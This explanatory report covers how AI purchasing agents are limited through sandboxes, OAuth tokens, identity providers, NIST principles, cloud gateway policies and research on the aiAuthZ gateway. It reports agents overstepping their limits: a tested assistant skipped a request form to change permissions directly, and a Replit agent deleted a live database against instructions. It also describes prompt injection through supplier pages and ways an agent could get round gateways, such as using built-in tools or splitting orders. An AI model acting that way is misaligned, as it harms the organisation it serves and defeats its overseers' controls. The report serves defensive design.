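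Signing in is a weaker boundary. Since 2 December a dot has been able to log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Hiding the password prevents its theft, but the dot can still use the account. One approval at a supplier's login page could therefore give it access to the company's order history and account settings as well as the paper.

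Purchases have a separate check. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November for some subscribers in the US. A dot can use it to fill a basket, but the user has to approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* adds that neither the dot nor the shop receives the card number. The user sees the items and the total cost before approving, so an attentive office manager could spot the handling kit, or the delivery charge that raises a $480 order to $515.

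She could not yet set a $500 limit for the wallet to enforce automatically. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* lists spending limits and advance approval of purchases as features OpenAI plans to add. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases without the wallet, using cards saved on a shop's website, and advises users to write a spending rule that covers every payment method. Such a rule is an instruction, and the guide warns, when discussing privacy, that instructing a dot isn't the same as restricting its access.

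A company could instead build the purchasing agent inside its ChatGPT workspace. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions there that change something need a person's approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can alter that setting. The approval requirement therefore depends on how well the company controls who can edit the agent.

Gemini's browsing and code run in virtual machines in Google's cloud. A component called Policy Guardian checks each command before it runs, using fixed rules for routine cases and a model for doubtful ones. Google has Gemini hand the browser to the user at sign-in pages, so the user can log in without showing the model a password. Google has loosened its limits on payments. In August, its Spark assistant left the user to complete every payment, according to Engadget's *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*. By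 mid-November, Gemini's task mode could pay by card in the US, using substitute card numbers from Visa and Mastercard, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

These products currently restrict where an agent can go more firmly than how much it can spend. That is a product decision. OpenAI could add a spending cap to its wallet at any time, but the cap would cover only purchases made through the wallet.

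### Where the provider's control ends

Providers can set these limits because they run the agent. An operator, meaning a company that uses a model through an API and runs its own software around it, has to build its own limits. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so operators can reuse it, but it can't make them use it or easily check whether they do. Anthropic says its servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from a request from any other program using the API, which is why it had to put the fix for the upload attack inside the virtual machine. OpenAI is in the operator's position when it runs persistent agents, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, on its own systems. It surrounds them with a sandbox, trusted control services, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring.

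In principle, a provider could check each order that its model proposes to an API customer and withhold any over $500. It would need to know the price, which the tool call may not include, and it wouldn't see the delivery charge that the shop adds later. The $2,000 monthly limit would be even harder to enforce, because if the company also had an agent from another provider, neither provider could calculate the total from its own records. The operator's software could also change an order after receiving it.

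The developer has even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Willison, for example, runs a version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. His requests don't go to Alibaba, so the company can't inspect or refuse them. Whoever runs the model can add or remove a sandbox around it, or retrain the model to ignore its original limits.

Outside tools are hard to control even in a provider's own product. A company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep the version it approved, but a remote tool runs on someone else's server, where its owner can change it at any time. For example, after a company approves a supplier's ordering tool, the supplier could change it so that every order includes express delivery. The agent would send the same request as before, but the company would pay more. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools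 in its directory, and advises treating any others as untrusted and trying them on fake data first.

The provider also can't set the rules inside other companies' systems. A connected app in ChatGPT can't open a file that the user has no right to see, because the system holding the file applies its own permissions. If a supplier's system allows the company's account to place $5,000 orders, the provider can't lower that limit. It can only try to block requests before they reach the supplier, and it can't block requests that don't pass through its own software.

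In all these cases, except for open-weight models already released, the provider still controls access to the model. It can decline to release one, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the damage the model could do too great. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which an executive said "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Withholding a model affects every customer, whatever software they run, so it is too broad a measure to enforce one company's $500 limit.

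A provider that notices a customer's agent misbehaving can also suspend the customer's account. The model then proposes no more orders for that customer, but orders the supplier has already accepted still stand. The agent's token for the supplier's system also keeps working until it expires or its issuer revokes it, so the agent could continue ordering with another provider's model.

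## What do identity providers decide about an agent's access?

An identity provider is a system that confirms who a person or program is and issues credentials that other systems accept. Companies buy these systems from firms like Okta and Microsoft. The provider decides whether the purchasing agent gets a token, which service should accept it, what permissions it carries and when it expires. It makes these decisions before the agent places an order, and it normally doesn't receive the order itself.

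### How the purchasing agent gets a token

In OAuth, the agent's runtime is the "client", a program that wants to use some of a person's authority. An authorization server issues tokens, and the supplier's ordering system accepts them. The current version of the MCP standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires authorization servers to follow the newer OAuth 2.1 rules. It lets the supplier run that server itself or leave it to someone else. The usual sequence is:

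1. The runtime sends the office manager's browser to the authorization server, with a request that names the ordering system and the permissions it wants.
2. She signs in, sees what the agent is requesting, and consents or refuses.
3. If she consents, the server returns a short-lived code through her browser, and the runtime exchanges the code for a token.
4. The runtime attaches the token to each call. The ordering system checks the token's signature and fields before it acts.

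The model takes no part in this exchange and doesn't need to see the token. A token for the purchasing agent might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Effect at the ordering system |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The supplier's authorization server | The signature has to match this server's key |
| Audience | The supplier's ordering system | Any other service should reject the token |
| Subject | The office manager | Shows whom the agent acts for |
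| Actor | The purchasing agent | Shows which program is calling |
| Scope | Read catalogue, create orders | Rules out refunds or changes to saved cards |
| Issued | 9:00 | |
| Expires | 10:00 | The system rejects later calls |

The fields follow a sample token in Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026), and that token also lasts an hour. Many tokens in use have no actor field, and a supplier that receives one can't tell the agent from the office manager.

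The audience field helps protect the company if one of its three suppliers is hacked. The intruder would receive the agent's token with the next order and could try it at the other two shops, which should reject it because the audience field names a different shop. Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients therefore have to name the intended service when they request a token, and servers have to validate the tokens they receive. According to the MCP security rules, this binding works only where the authorization server supports it.

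The issuer matters for a similar reason, since an agent that deals with many authorization servers could be tricked into sending one server's authorization code or credentials to another. In the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, a client must check the issuer's name whenever the server's response includes it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard, says a client's credentials also stay bound to the server that issued them.

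The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends starting with the minimum scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. The purchasing agent could begin with permission to read the catalogue and request the "create orders" scope only once it has filled a basket.

This applies only where a tool uses authorization, which the Model Context Protocol makes optional. Tools that run on the user's computer instead get their credentials from the environment they run in, often from a settings file. An ordering tool installed that way could use the same unrestricted key for years.

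### A borrowed identity or its own?

The quickest way to set up the purchasing agent is to give it the office manager's login, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes as common among both individuals and companies. The agent can then do everything she can, including things unrelated to buying paper. If the supplier disputes an order, its log lists her as the buyer and has no record of the agent.

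NIST points out that static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) don't prove identity, so anyone who finds one can use it, and that many give access to everything the service offers. Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it too, though for a shorter time and a narrower purpose. One remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a secret key that the client keeps, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

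In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would give every agent its own identity and not allow borrowed logins. An agent working for the business as a whole would use only that identity. When it does a task for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both are allowed to do. The purchasing agent, for example, would use only its own identity for a standing monthly order of paper, and would add the office manager's when she asks for something.

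When an agent acts for a user, it can do only what both of them are allowed to do. Suppose an office manager may place orders up to $1,000 and view the payroll, and the agent may place orders up to $500 with three suppliers. When acting for the manager, the agent can place orders up to $500 with those suppliers but can't view the payroll. If an intern with no purchasing rights asks for a printer, the agent can't order it. If the company had given the agent a shared account instead, the order would have gone through, and the agent would have been a "confused deputy", using the account's permissions to do something the intern isn't allowed to do.

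Giving each agent a separate identity means someone has to register it and answer for it. Okta's directory lists agents alongside employees, assigns each a human owner, and can import agents built on Salesforce, Amazon, Microsoft and ServiceNow systems. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, offered since 2025, also gives agents identities in the same directory as a company's staff. Neither directory controls an agent that an employee builds with a copied key and never registers. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy registration procedures drive people to build such agents, so registering an agent has to be easier than bypassing registration.

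### Narrower tokens

Suppose the company's assistant passes the paper order to a second agent that specialises in purchasing. If the assistant forwards its own token, the second agent gets all of the assistant's permissions. With token exchange, an extension of OAuth, an authorization server exchanges the assistant's token for a new one issued for a particular recipient and purpose. The new token can keep the office manager as its subject and list every program in the chain.

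Okta describes a request passing through such a chain. An employee asks a chat application a question, an orchestrating agent passes it to a research agent, and the research agent queries a database. By the end, the token permits only reading that database, and it contains the identities of the employee, both agents and the chat application. This narrowing isn't automatic. If the server that issues tokens grants whatever an agent requests, a token can carry broad permissions, and the identities in it will help show who misused them but won't prevent the misuse.

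Scopes are also too blunt for a spending limit, because a scope such as "create orders" covers an order of any size. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let a token carry structured details, such as permission for one order of at most $500 from one named supplier. These details have no effect unless the supplier's system reads them and checks the order against them.

This could enforce the $500 limit, but not the monthly one. Five tokens, each good for one order of up to $500, permit $2,500 of spending, even though each order is valid on its own. To hold the agent to $2,000 a month, some system has to keep a running total across all three suppliers and check it before each order. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

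An authorization server must also verify that the program requesting a token really is the purchasing agent. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs ("workloads"), replaces stored passwords, which can be stolen, with cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, examines the program and where it is running before issuing one. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this start-up identity separate from any permission to act, so that someone who steals it doesn't gain the right to place orders. The identity also covers only the runtime, so it stays valid even if a product page has misled the model inside.

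### Consent by the company instead of the employee

Under ordinary MCP authorization, each employee connects each service separately. A company with 50 staff and three suppliers could face 150 consent screens, with no central control over what employees approve. Okta's Cross App Access moves these approvals to the company's identity provider. MCP has adopted it as an extension, which *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) declared stable in June.

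When the office manager signs in, the client application asks the company's identity provider for permission to contact the supplier's service. The provider checks her role and the company's policy, then issues a short-lived, single-use grant. The client takes the grant to the supplier's authorization server, which verifies it and issues its own access token without showing her a consent screen.

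The company and the supplier therefore both decide what the agent can access. The company can withhold the grant, and the supplier can issue a narrower token than the client requested, or none. Atlassian, which makes project management software, has this arrangement in private beta. It validates the company's grant and then issues a token with its own scopes.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and the Model Context Protocol announcement lists Figma, Asana and Linear among the services that support it. Anthropic supports it in Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. Like any other applicant, Claude can request a token for the supplier's system, but Anthropic cannot issue one that the supplier would accept.

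Central control should reduce the number of prompts people approve without reading, and it makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But an administrator who enables the wrong service exposes everyone in the group at once. The policy also covers only whether the agent may connect to a supplier, not what it may buy there.

### Three ways to delegate an order

In the simplest form of delegation, the agent holds a token that grants it authority to act. The supplier accepts any call with a valid token, even when no person is present. This suits routine purchases, but a mistaken or hijacked agent can use every permission the token grants until it expires.

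Alternatively, the office manager keeps the authority and approves each step. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test that shows why a company might want this. An assistant was supposed to file access requests for staff. No one attacked it, but when a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, it skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly.

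The article proposes that each approval cover one exact action. The system shows the employee what the agent will submit, then records the agent, her account, the item and the permitted action. It accepts a matching submission only once. If the reply is lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The purchasing agent, for example, could not use approval for ten boxes at $480 to order eleven, and retrying after a network failure would not place a second order.

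Such an approval gives no protection if the agent can click the button itself. For riskier actions, the article therefore recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on the employee's passkey device. Frequent prompts also make people careless, as happened with Claude Code's users. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals keep sending sign-in prompts to someone's phone until the victim accepts one to make the prompts stop.

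In the third arrangement, the service checks both the agent and the user when the call arrives. This can catch a change that the token doesn't reflect, for example if the office manager lost her purchasing role at 9:20 and the agent is still using a token from 9:00. But the service needs to know who she is and what she may do. A company's own database can look that up, but an outside supplier may recognise the company's account and have no record of her. The supplier then has to rely on the identity provider's information about her.

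A company can combine these approaches. For example, the purchasing agent could use a token to place orders under $500 with the three approved suppliers and need the office manager's approval for anything else, while each supplier checks that the company's account is still in good standing.

### A valid token for the wrong order

A token can't show that an order serves the task. The order for the $450 games console would still pass the token check, because the token's issuer, audience, subject and scope would all be correct. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient, content or purpose.

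A proposed improvement on current credentials, the "authorization envelope", would set out the permitted operations, the items they apply to, the recipients, the time window and how far the agent may delegate. The difficulty is that a user's request may not specify these limits. If an office manager writes only that the printers are nearly out of paper, someone has to translate that into "ten boxes of A4, at most $500, today".

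If the model translates her message into the envelope after reading a supplier's page, an instruction hidden on that page can corrupt both the envelope and the order. If she writes the envelope herself, she is back to approving every purchase. A partial solution is for the model to write the envelope from her message alone, before it reads anything from outside, and for ordinary code to enforce it. This would block the $90 handling kit, but it would also block legitimate changes, such as switching brands when the usual one is out of stock, until she approved them.

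### Revocation, and access that outlives its task

An authorization server can revoke a token, but the supplier may not find out. Many services verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer because this is faster. If the office manager notices a strange order at 9:10 and the company revokes the agent's access, the agent's token may keep working until it expires at 10:00.

Shorter access token lifetimes narrow that gap, but they help less if the agent also holds a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens without another sign-in. Thakker calls a refresh token kept beside the agent "a long-lived secret by another name". Alternatively, the identity provider can tell services that it has revoked access. Okta has begun using the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing security alerts between systems, to trigger revocation when it detects a risk, but immediate shutdown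 across every connected service is still only planned.

The fields are also trustworthy only if the issuer's signing key is secure. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* describes a case NIST cites in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. In September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published final guidance on protecting such keys and on managing and revoking tokens.

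More often, nobody tries to revoke the access, and the agent can still place orders after the paper it ordered has arrived. Surapani and colleagues would withdraw an agent's authority when its task ends, its model or prompt changes, or it loses a tool. They would also require a fresh review when an agent gains tools, because an agent approved to read a calendar poses a different risk once it can make payments.

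In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft, to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, attributes the scale of the theft to access that was broader than any single workflow needed and that companies rarely revisited. According to Okta, some tokens had stayed active for months after the work they were issued for had ended. Kovalsky and Okta both sell products meant to prevent this, but NIST also recommends the remedies they imply, narrower scopes and earlier expiry.

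The Drift attackers used an agent's access from outside, but an agent can also cause damage without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. Okta says 1,206 customer records were lost in seconds. Lemkin later restored the data.

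Lemkin's instruction failed because the agent's access to the live database included the power to delete it. In its analysis, Okta emphasises that agents act too fast for a person to approve every operation, and proposes several of its own products. A simpler restriction, a credential that allowed the agent to change only a test copy, would have prevented the deletion, because the live database would have rejected the command whatever the model had concluded about Lemkin's wishes. Replit afterwards began separating test databases from live ones.

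### What has NIST decided?

NIST has been trying to work out which of these methods companies should adopt. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from February to April 2026, asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie its identity to that of the person who approves its work. It proposed a project to build and test examples using products already on sale. The project would start with agents used inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. The paper left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and a supplier would see the purchasing agent as one of these.

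The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of Galluzzo's November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In one response, the digital identity company SpruceID argued that agents need their own identities and criticised current practice for relying on human approval at each interaction.

NIST set out ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have a distinct identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

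NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't satisfy all ten principles. In September its cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and deploy software, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports. Demonstrations for companies and consumers are to follow, and then a practice guide with example designs and build instructions. As of early December 2026, the centre has not published the guide.

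## What do cloud platforms and API gateways check on each call?

A cloud platform, which rents out computers, storage and databases, can check the purchasing agent's order as the agent sends it, after the identity provider has finished its work. The largest platforms, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, have long applied access rules to their own resources, such as stored files and database tables. They now also offer gateways that apply a policy to an agent's tool calls, including calls to tools that other companies run.

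### Access rules on the resource

AWS and Google both call their access rules Identity and Access Management (IAM). A rule names a person or program, an operation and a resource, and the platform applies it to every request for that resource. An agent that uses a developer's credentials therefore gets the developer's permissions, which may include permission to delete resources that an agent shouldn't delete.

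AWS lets companies treat requests from agents differently from requests people make themselves. When an agent goes through one of the MCP servers that AWS runs, the server marks the request, and access rules can test for the mark. For example, a company can let its developers delete stored files but refuse any deletion request that carries the mark. One of these servers can reach more than 15,000 AWS functions, so companies have good reason to block the destructive ones.

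However, AWS warns that MCP servers which customers run themselves don't add the mark automatically. AWS commands that an agent typed into a terminal would presumably lack it too, and the storage service could not distinguish the agent from the developer. The developer's company can avoid this problem by giving the agent its own identity, with no permission to delete. At its latest annual conference, AWS unveiled a product for this, IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

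A rule can also stop working without anyone in the company changing it. AWS used to have special permissions for calling its MCP server, and a company could block agents by denying those permissions. AWS has since replaced them with the marks, and warns that rules denying the old permissions no longer have any effect. An administrator who missed the change would still see the rule in the settings, but agents would get through.

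Google requires two permissions for calls to its own MCP tools. In an example from Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, an agent requests details of a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The call fails unless the caller has permission both to use MCP tools and to read that dataset. A company can also add a rule from Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, which blocks every tool that isn't labeled read-only. This includes tools with no label, which count as able to make changes.

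Rules like these could stop the purchasing agent from editing the list of approved suppliers, if the company keeps that list in its cloud. But they can't limit the order, because it takes effect in the supplier's system. To limit the order, the company has to check the agent's call to the supplier on its way out.

### An order's route through a gateway

Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, includes a gateway between an agent and its tools. AgentCore's policy feature came out of preview in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the design. The design treats the model as untrusted, and it also keeps the rules out of the tools, because rules scattered through many tools' code are hard to audit.

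Suppose the office manager asks for ten boxes of paper and the model proposes a $480 order. Steps 2 to 4 below follow the refund example in AWS's *Policy Overview*.

1. The runtime sends the call to the gateway with a token from the company's identity provider. The gateway verifies the token's signature, audience and expiry time.
2. The gateway reads the message to find the tool's name, here "create order", and its arguments: the supplier, the item, the quantity and the total.
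3. It sends the decision point a structured question, made up of the user's identity and role from the token, the tool, the gateway's own name and the arguments.
4. The decision point compares the question with the company's policies and returns allow or deny.
5. After an "allow", the gateway attaches the credential for the supplier's ordering system and forwards the call. After a "deny", the agent gets an error and the supplier receives nothing.
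6. The gateway logs the decision.

The agent needs a token only for the gateway and never holds the supplier's credential.

AWS's gateway also leaves tools off the list the agent sees if the policy would always refuse them. AWS argues that a model can't call a tool it doesn't know exists. A model could in fact guess a tool's name, but the gateway would then refuse the call at step 4.

### A policy for the purchasing agent

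AWS's policies are in Cedar, an open-source language that the company developed for access rules. One for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Ordering__create_order",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "purchasing" &&
  ["supplier-a", "supplier-b", "supplier-c"]
    .contains(context.input.supplier) &&
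  context.input.total_cents <= 50000
};
```

The policy permits an order if the user has a purchasing role, the supplier is one of the three and the total is at most $500. The total is in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. The company doesn't need a separate rule to refuse other orders, because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. If the company adds a "forbid" policy, it overrides any "permit" policy that applies to the same request.

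Now suppose that the office manager asks for eleven boxes instead of ten:

| | Ten boxes | Eleven boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the token | Purchasing | Purchasing |
| Supplier | supplier-a | supplier-a |
| Total | 48,000 cents | 52,800 cents |
| Condition that fails | None | Total over 50,000 |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The agent can report the refusal to the office manager. It can also order six boxes and then another five, and the policy would permit both orders. Cedar policies don't keep track of earlier orders, because AWS left stateful operations out of the language to keep decisions quick and predictable. The $2,000 monthly limit is hard to enforce for the same reason.

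The company could keep the running total in its own program and have the gateway consult it. AgentCore allows such programs, called interceptors. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026) describes an agent that queries company data. An interceptor checks the user's role and issues a narrower token, Cedar checks the tool call, and the data service returns only the rows and columns that user may see. In the purchasing company, an interceptor could look up the month's spending and refuse the fifth $480 order, provided every order goes through the same gateway. It would also have to count orders still in progress, or two orders sent at the same moment could both pass.

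A less obvious weakness of the policy is that the model writes the supplier and the total, although it can't change the role, which comes from a signed token. If a hidden instruction causes the model to put 48,000 in the total field of a $900 order, the policy will permit the order. For a rule on these arguments to work, the ordering tool has to calculate the price itself, or treat the model's figure as a maximum and reject a basket that costs more.

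### Mistakes in the policy itself

People also write policies that don't do what they intended. AWS translates Cedar policies into mathematical formulas and searches them for contradictions, rules that permit everything, and rules that cancel each other out. In one of its examples, a company forbids bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then narrows the ban to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 now qualifies for the discount, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. The analysis shows that the new version permits more than the old one.

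AWS has since built a larger product around this method. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight as a preview service in which a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Before approving a policy change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to use Greenlight for the thousands of lending rules its agents must follow.

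Using a language model to draft the rules is sensible because a person can correct a bad draft before it takes effect. A mathematical check can find rules that conflict, but not a mistake such as writing "at most $500" when the limit should have included delivery.

### How Google's and Microsoft's gateways differ

Google's Agent Gateway has a similar default. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* explains that agents can reach only the tools and addresses an administrator has authorized, and that the gateway blocks remote tools missing from the company's registry unless the company chooses otherwise. But its ordinary rules are coarser than AWS's. The attributes they can check, listed in Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, include the agent's identity, the tool's name, whether the tool is labeled read-only, and the host and path of a web address, but not the values of a tool's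 arguments. A rule can therefore permit "create order" but can't limit the order to $500.

Google has two ways to fill that gap. One, described in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, lets a company connect its own decision service. The gateway passes each call to that service, which can read the order and compare the total with any limit. In Google's sample settings, the gateway waits one second for a reply and blocks the call if none comes.

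The other way is to write the limit in plain English and let a language model apply it. One sample rule in Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* disallows automatic refunds above $75. The gateway intercepts the model's response and sends the proposed tool call, the user's request, the conversation and the rules to a second model. The second model judges whether the call breaks a rule and whether it fits the user's request. If the call fails either test, the gateway removes it before the response reaches the agent.

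Such a check could catch the $450 games console and the "handling kit", but it has the same weakness as any second model that reviews an agent. Google Cloud advises administrators not to use phrases like "try to avoid", because the wording affects the result. A company would do better to use a model to check whether a purchase counts as "office supplies" and ordinary code to enforce the $500 limit. Google similarly presents these rules as an addition to access control, not a replacement for it.

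Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* describes a gateway for Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. The sample policies cap the number of calls a minute, admit only trusted network addresses and strip sensitive headers, but none examines an order. At the time, the gateway handled only MCP tools created in the Foundry portal after it was connected, and it excluded tools that use Microsoft-managed OAuth. Owners had to recreate older tools to bring them under the gateway.

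Microsoft's *ADR 0026* (2026), a design proposal from May, says that some Foundry agents call their tools from Microsoft's own servers, so the calls can miss the gateway that requests to the model pass through. A company could then have a complete record of its agent's requests to the model but no control over the tool calls that followed. In August, Microsoft released a preview of a separate gateway for models, MCP servers and tools, as InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026) reports.

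| Gateway | What its ordinary rules test | Can they cap an order at $500? | Calls it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | User's identity and role, tool, argument values | Yes | Calls the operator doesn't route through it |
| Google Agent Gateway | Agent's identity, tool name, read-only label, host and path | Only with an added decision service | Outgoing calls by agents that run outside Google Cloud |
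| Microsoft Foundry (preview) | Call rate, network address, headers | Not in Microsoft's examples | Existing tools, tools with managed OAuth, tools that don't use MCP |

None of these checks requires help from the company that trained the model. Google's plain-English rules work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral as well as its own, and Microsoft's newer gateway can sit in front of models hosted by AWS and Google. Google also trains models, but it enforces these limits as the owner of the network the calls cross.

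### Why identity companies want a place in the path

The identity companies Okta and Ping Identity have started checking individual calls. A supplier may keep accepting an agent's token after the company has revoked the agent's access, but a gateway run by the identity provider can refuse the agent's next call.

Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a common shortcut of pasting permanent keys for GitHub and Slack into an agent's settings file. Okta's Agent Gateway instead keeps the keys and gives the agent a short-lived token that works only with the gateway. The gateway records both the agent and the person behind each call. So far, Okta offers it only as a research release.

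Okta contrasts this with traditional gateways, which it says handle traffic without knowing which user is behind a call. That is true of many older products, but AWS's gateway already checks the user's identity and role and logs each decision. Okta's stronger argument is that a company may use agents from Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce and would rather not write the same rules separately for each.

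Ping has connected its decision service, PingAuthorize, to Google's gateway, which holds a call while PingAuthorize decides whether to allow it. Ping Identity's *Runtime Identity for Agent and Tool Traffic* (2026) demonstrates this with a shopping agent that can buy a $100 backpack or a $10,000 package for a team event. Any employee may buy the backpack but only a manager may buy the package, so PingAuthorize refuses a non-manager's request for the package even though the agent and the tool are the same. Google's ordinary rules lack this check on the order.

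Each such pairing needs a shared format for requests and answers. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines one. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and some context, and the decision point returns true or false. In the purchasing example, the subject would be the office manager, the action would be "create order", the resource would be the supplier's ordering system, and the context would include the $480 total. A company whose gateway uses AuthZEN could change its decision service without rebuilding the gateway. The standard does not cover the policy that determines the answer, and it can't ensure that the gateway refuses a call when the answer is "false".

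### What researchers have measured

Three research systems check agents' actions at different points. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, applies rules to each tool call within the agent's software. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, adds access policies for MCP servers. Surapani and colleagues note that these servers often run with broad access to their host computers. aiAuthZ runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials.

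In *aiAuthZ*, its developer Kodathala (2026) argues that the check must run outside the agent's process, because an attacker who takes over that process can reach any rule inside it, as in Progent. This is Anderson's first condition, that the check must be tamper-proof. aiAuthZ also has each user sign every message with a secret key, so text on a web page that is made to look like the owner's message will lack the owner's signature.

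Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. He ran each attack five times and counted it as a success if the model made the dangerous call at least once. He also ran two models on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

| Test | Without aiAuthZ | With aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|
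| Eight attacks, 15 models: share that reached the tool | 0% to 75%, depending on the model | 0% for every model |
| AgentDojo banking: successful attacks | 0% for both models | 0% for both models |
| AgentDojo banking: ordinary tasks completed | 100% for both models | 80% for both models |
| AgentDojo banking: tasks Gemini 3 Flash completed under attack | 60% | 40% |

The fall to 0% in the first row is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test treated the caller as someone else, so the gateway was bound to refuse. Kodathala acknowledges this and emphasizes the consistency across models instead. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks and Claude Opus 4.8 refused four, but the result at the tool was the same, so a company could change models without changing how well its limits hold.

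Kodathala compared three designs on nine of the *Agents of Chaos* cases. The full system blocked all nine attacks, a version that checked arguments but not who had sent each message blocked four, and one that relied on delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five attacks that only the full system blocked, the attacker posed as someone else and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. Because the second design didn't check who was asking, its policy had to allow the tool for everyone or no one. However, Kodathala rebuilt the two weaker designs himself, and the token design was never meant to work without a policy engine.

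The banking result is more relevant to the purchasing agent. A hidden instruction on a supplier's page takes effect while the agent works for the office manager, so her signature is genuine and checking it doesn't stop the attack. aiAuthZ blocked seven payments, payment changes and password changes that attackers had prompted, mainly by using a list of known payees similar to the list of three suppliers. Any other gateway with the same list would have blocked them too.

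The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which caused the drop from 100% to 80%. Because the test was so small that one payment changed the score by 20 points, the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office. The company would have the same problem whenever it wanted to pay a fourth supplier. The attacks had failed against both models even without aiAuthZ, so Kodathala accepts that the gateway did more harm than good on this test.

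aiAuthZ added negligible delay, taking at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision, while the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond. The decision time excludes the time a call takes to cross the network if the check runs on a separate machine. He cites a typical delay of 53 milliseconds, also too short for someone ordering paper to notice, for a different system that looks up its policy in the cloud.

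### Calls that go round the gateway

A gateway can block only the calls it receives. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent runtimes and left on their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. The purchasing agent could likewise buy things without going through the gateway if it could open a browser in which the office manager had saved her card.

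Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can scan the agent's settings for tools that overlap with the gateway's. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or the operator can keep every credential on the gateway, so that any call that bypasses it has no credentials.

The last remedy works only if the service refuses calls that lack the credential. The company gateway's $500 limit is binding because the supplier rejects every order that doesn't come through the gateway. If the supplier let anyone with a saved card check out as a guest, the gateway couldn't prevent an order through the website.

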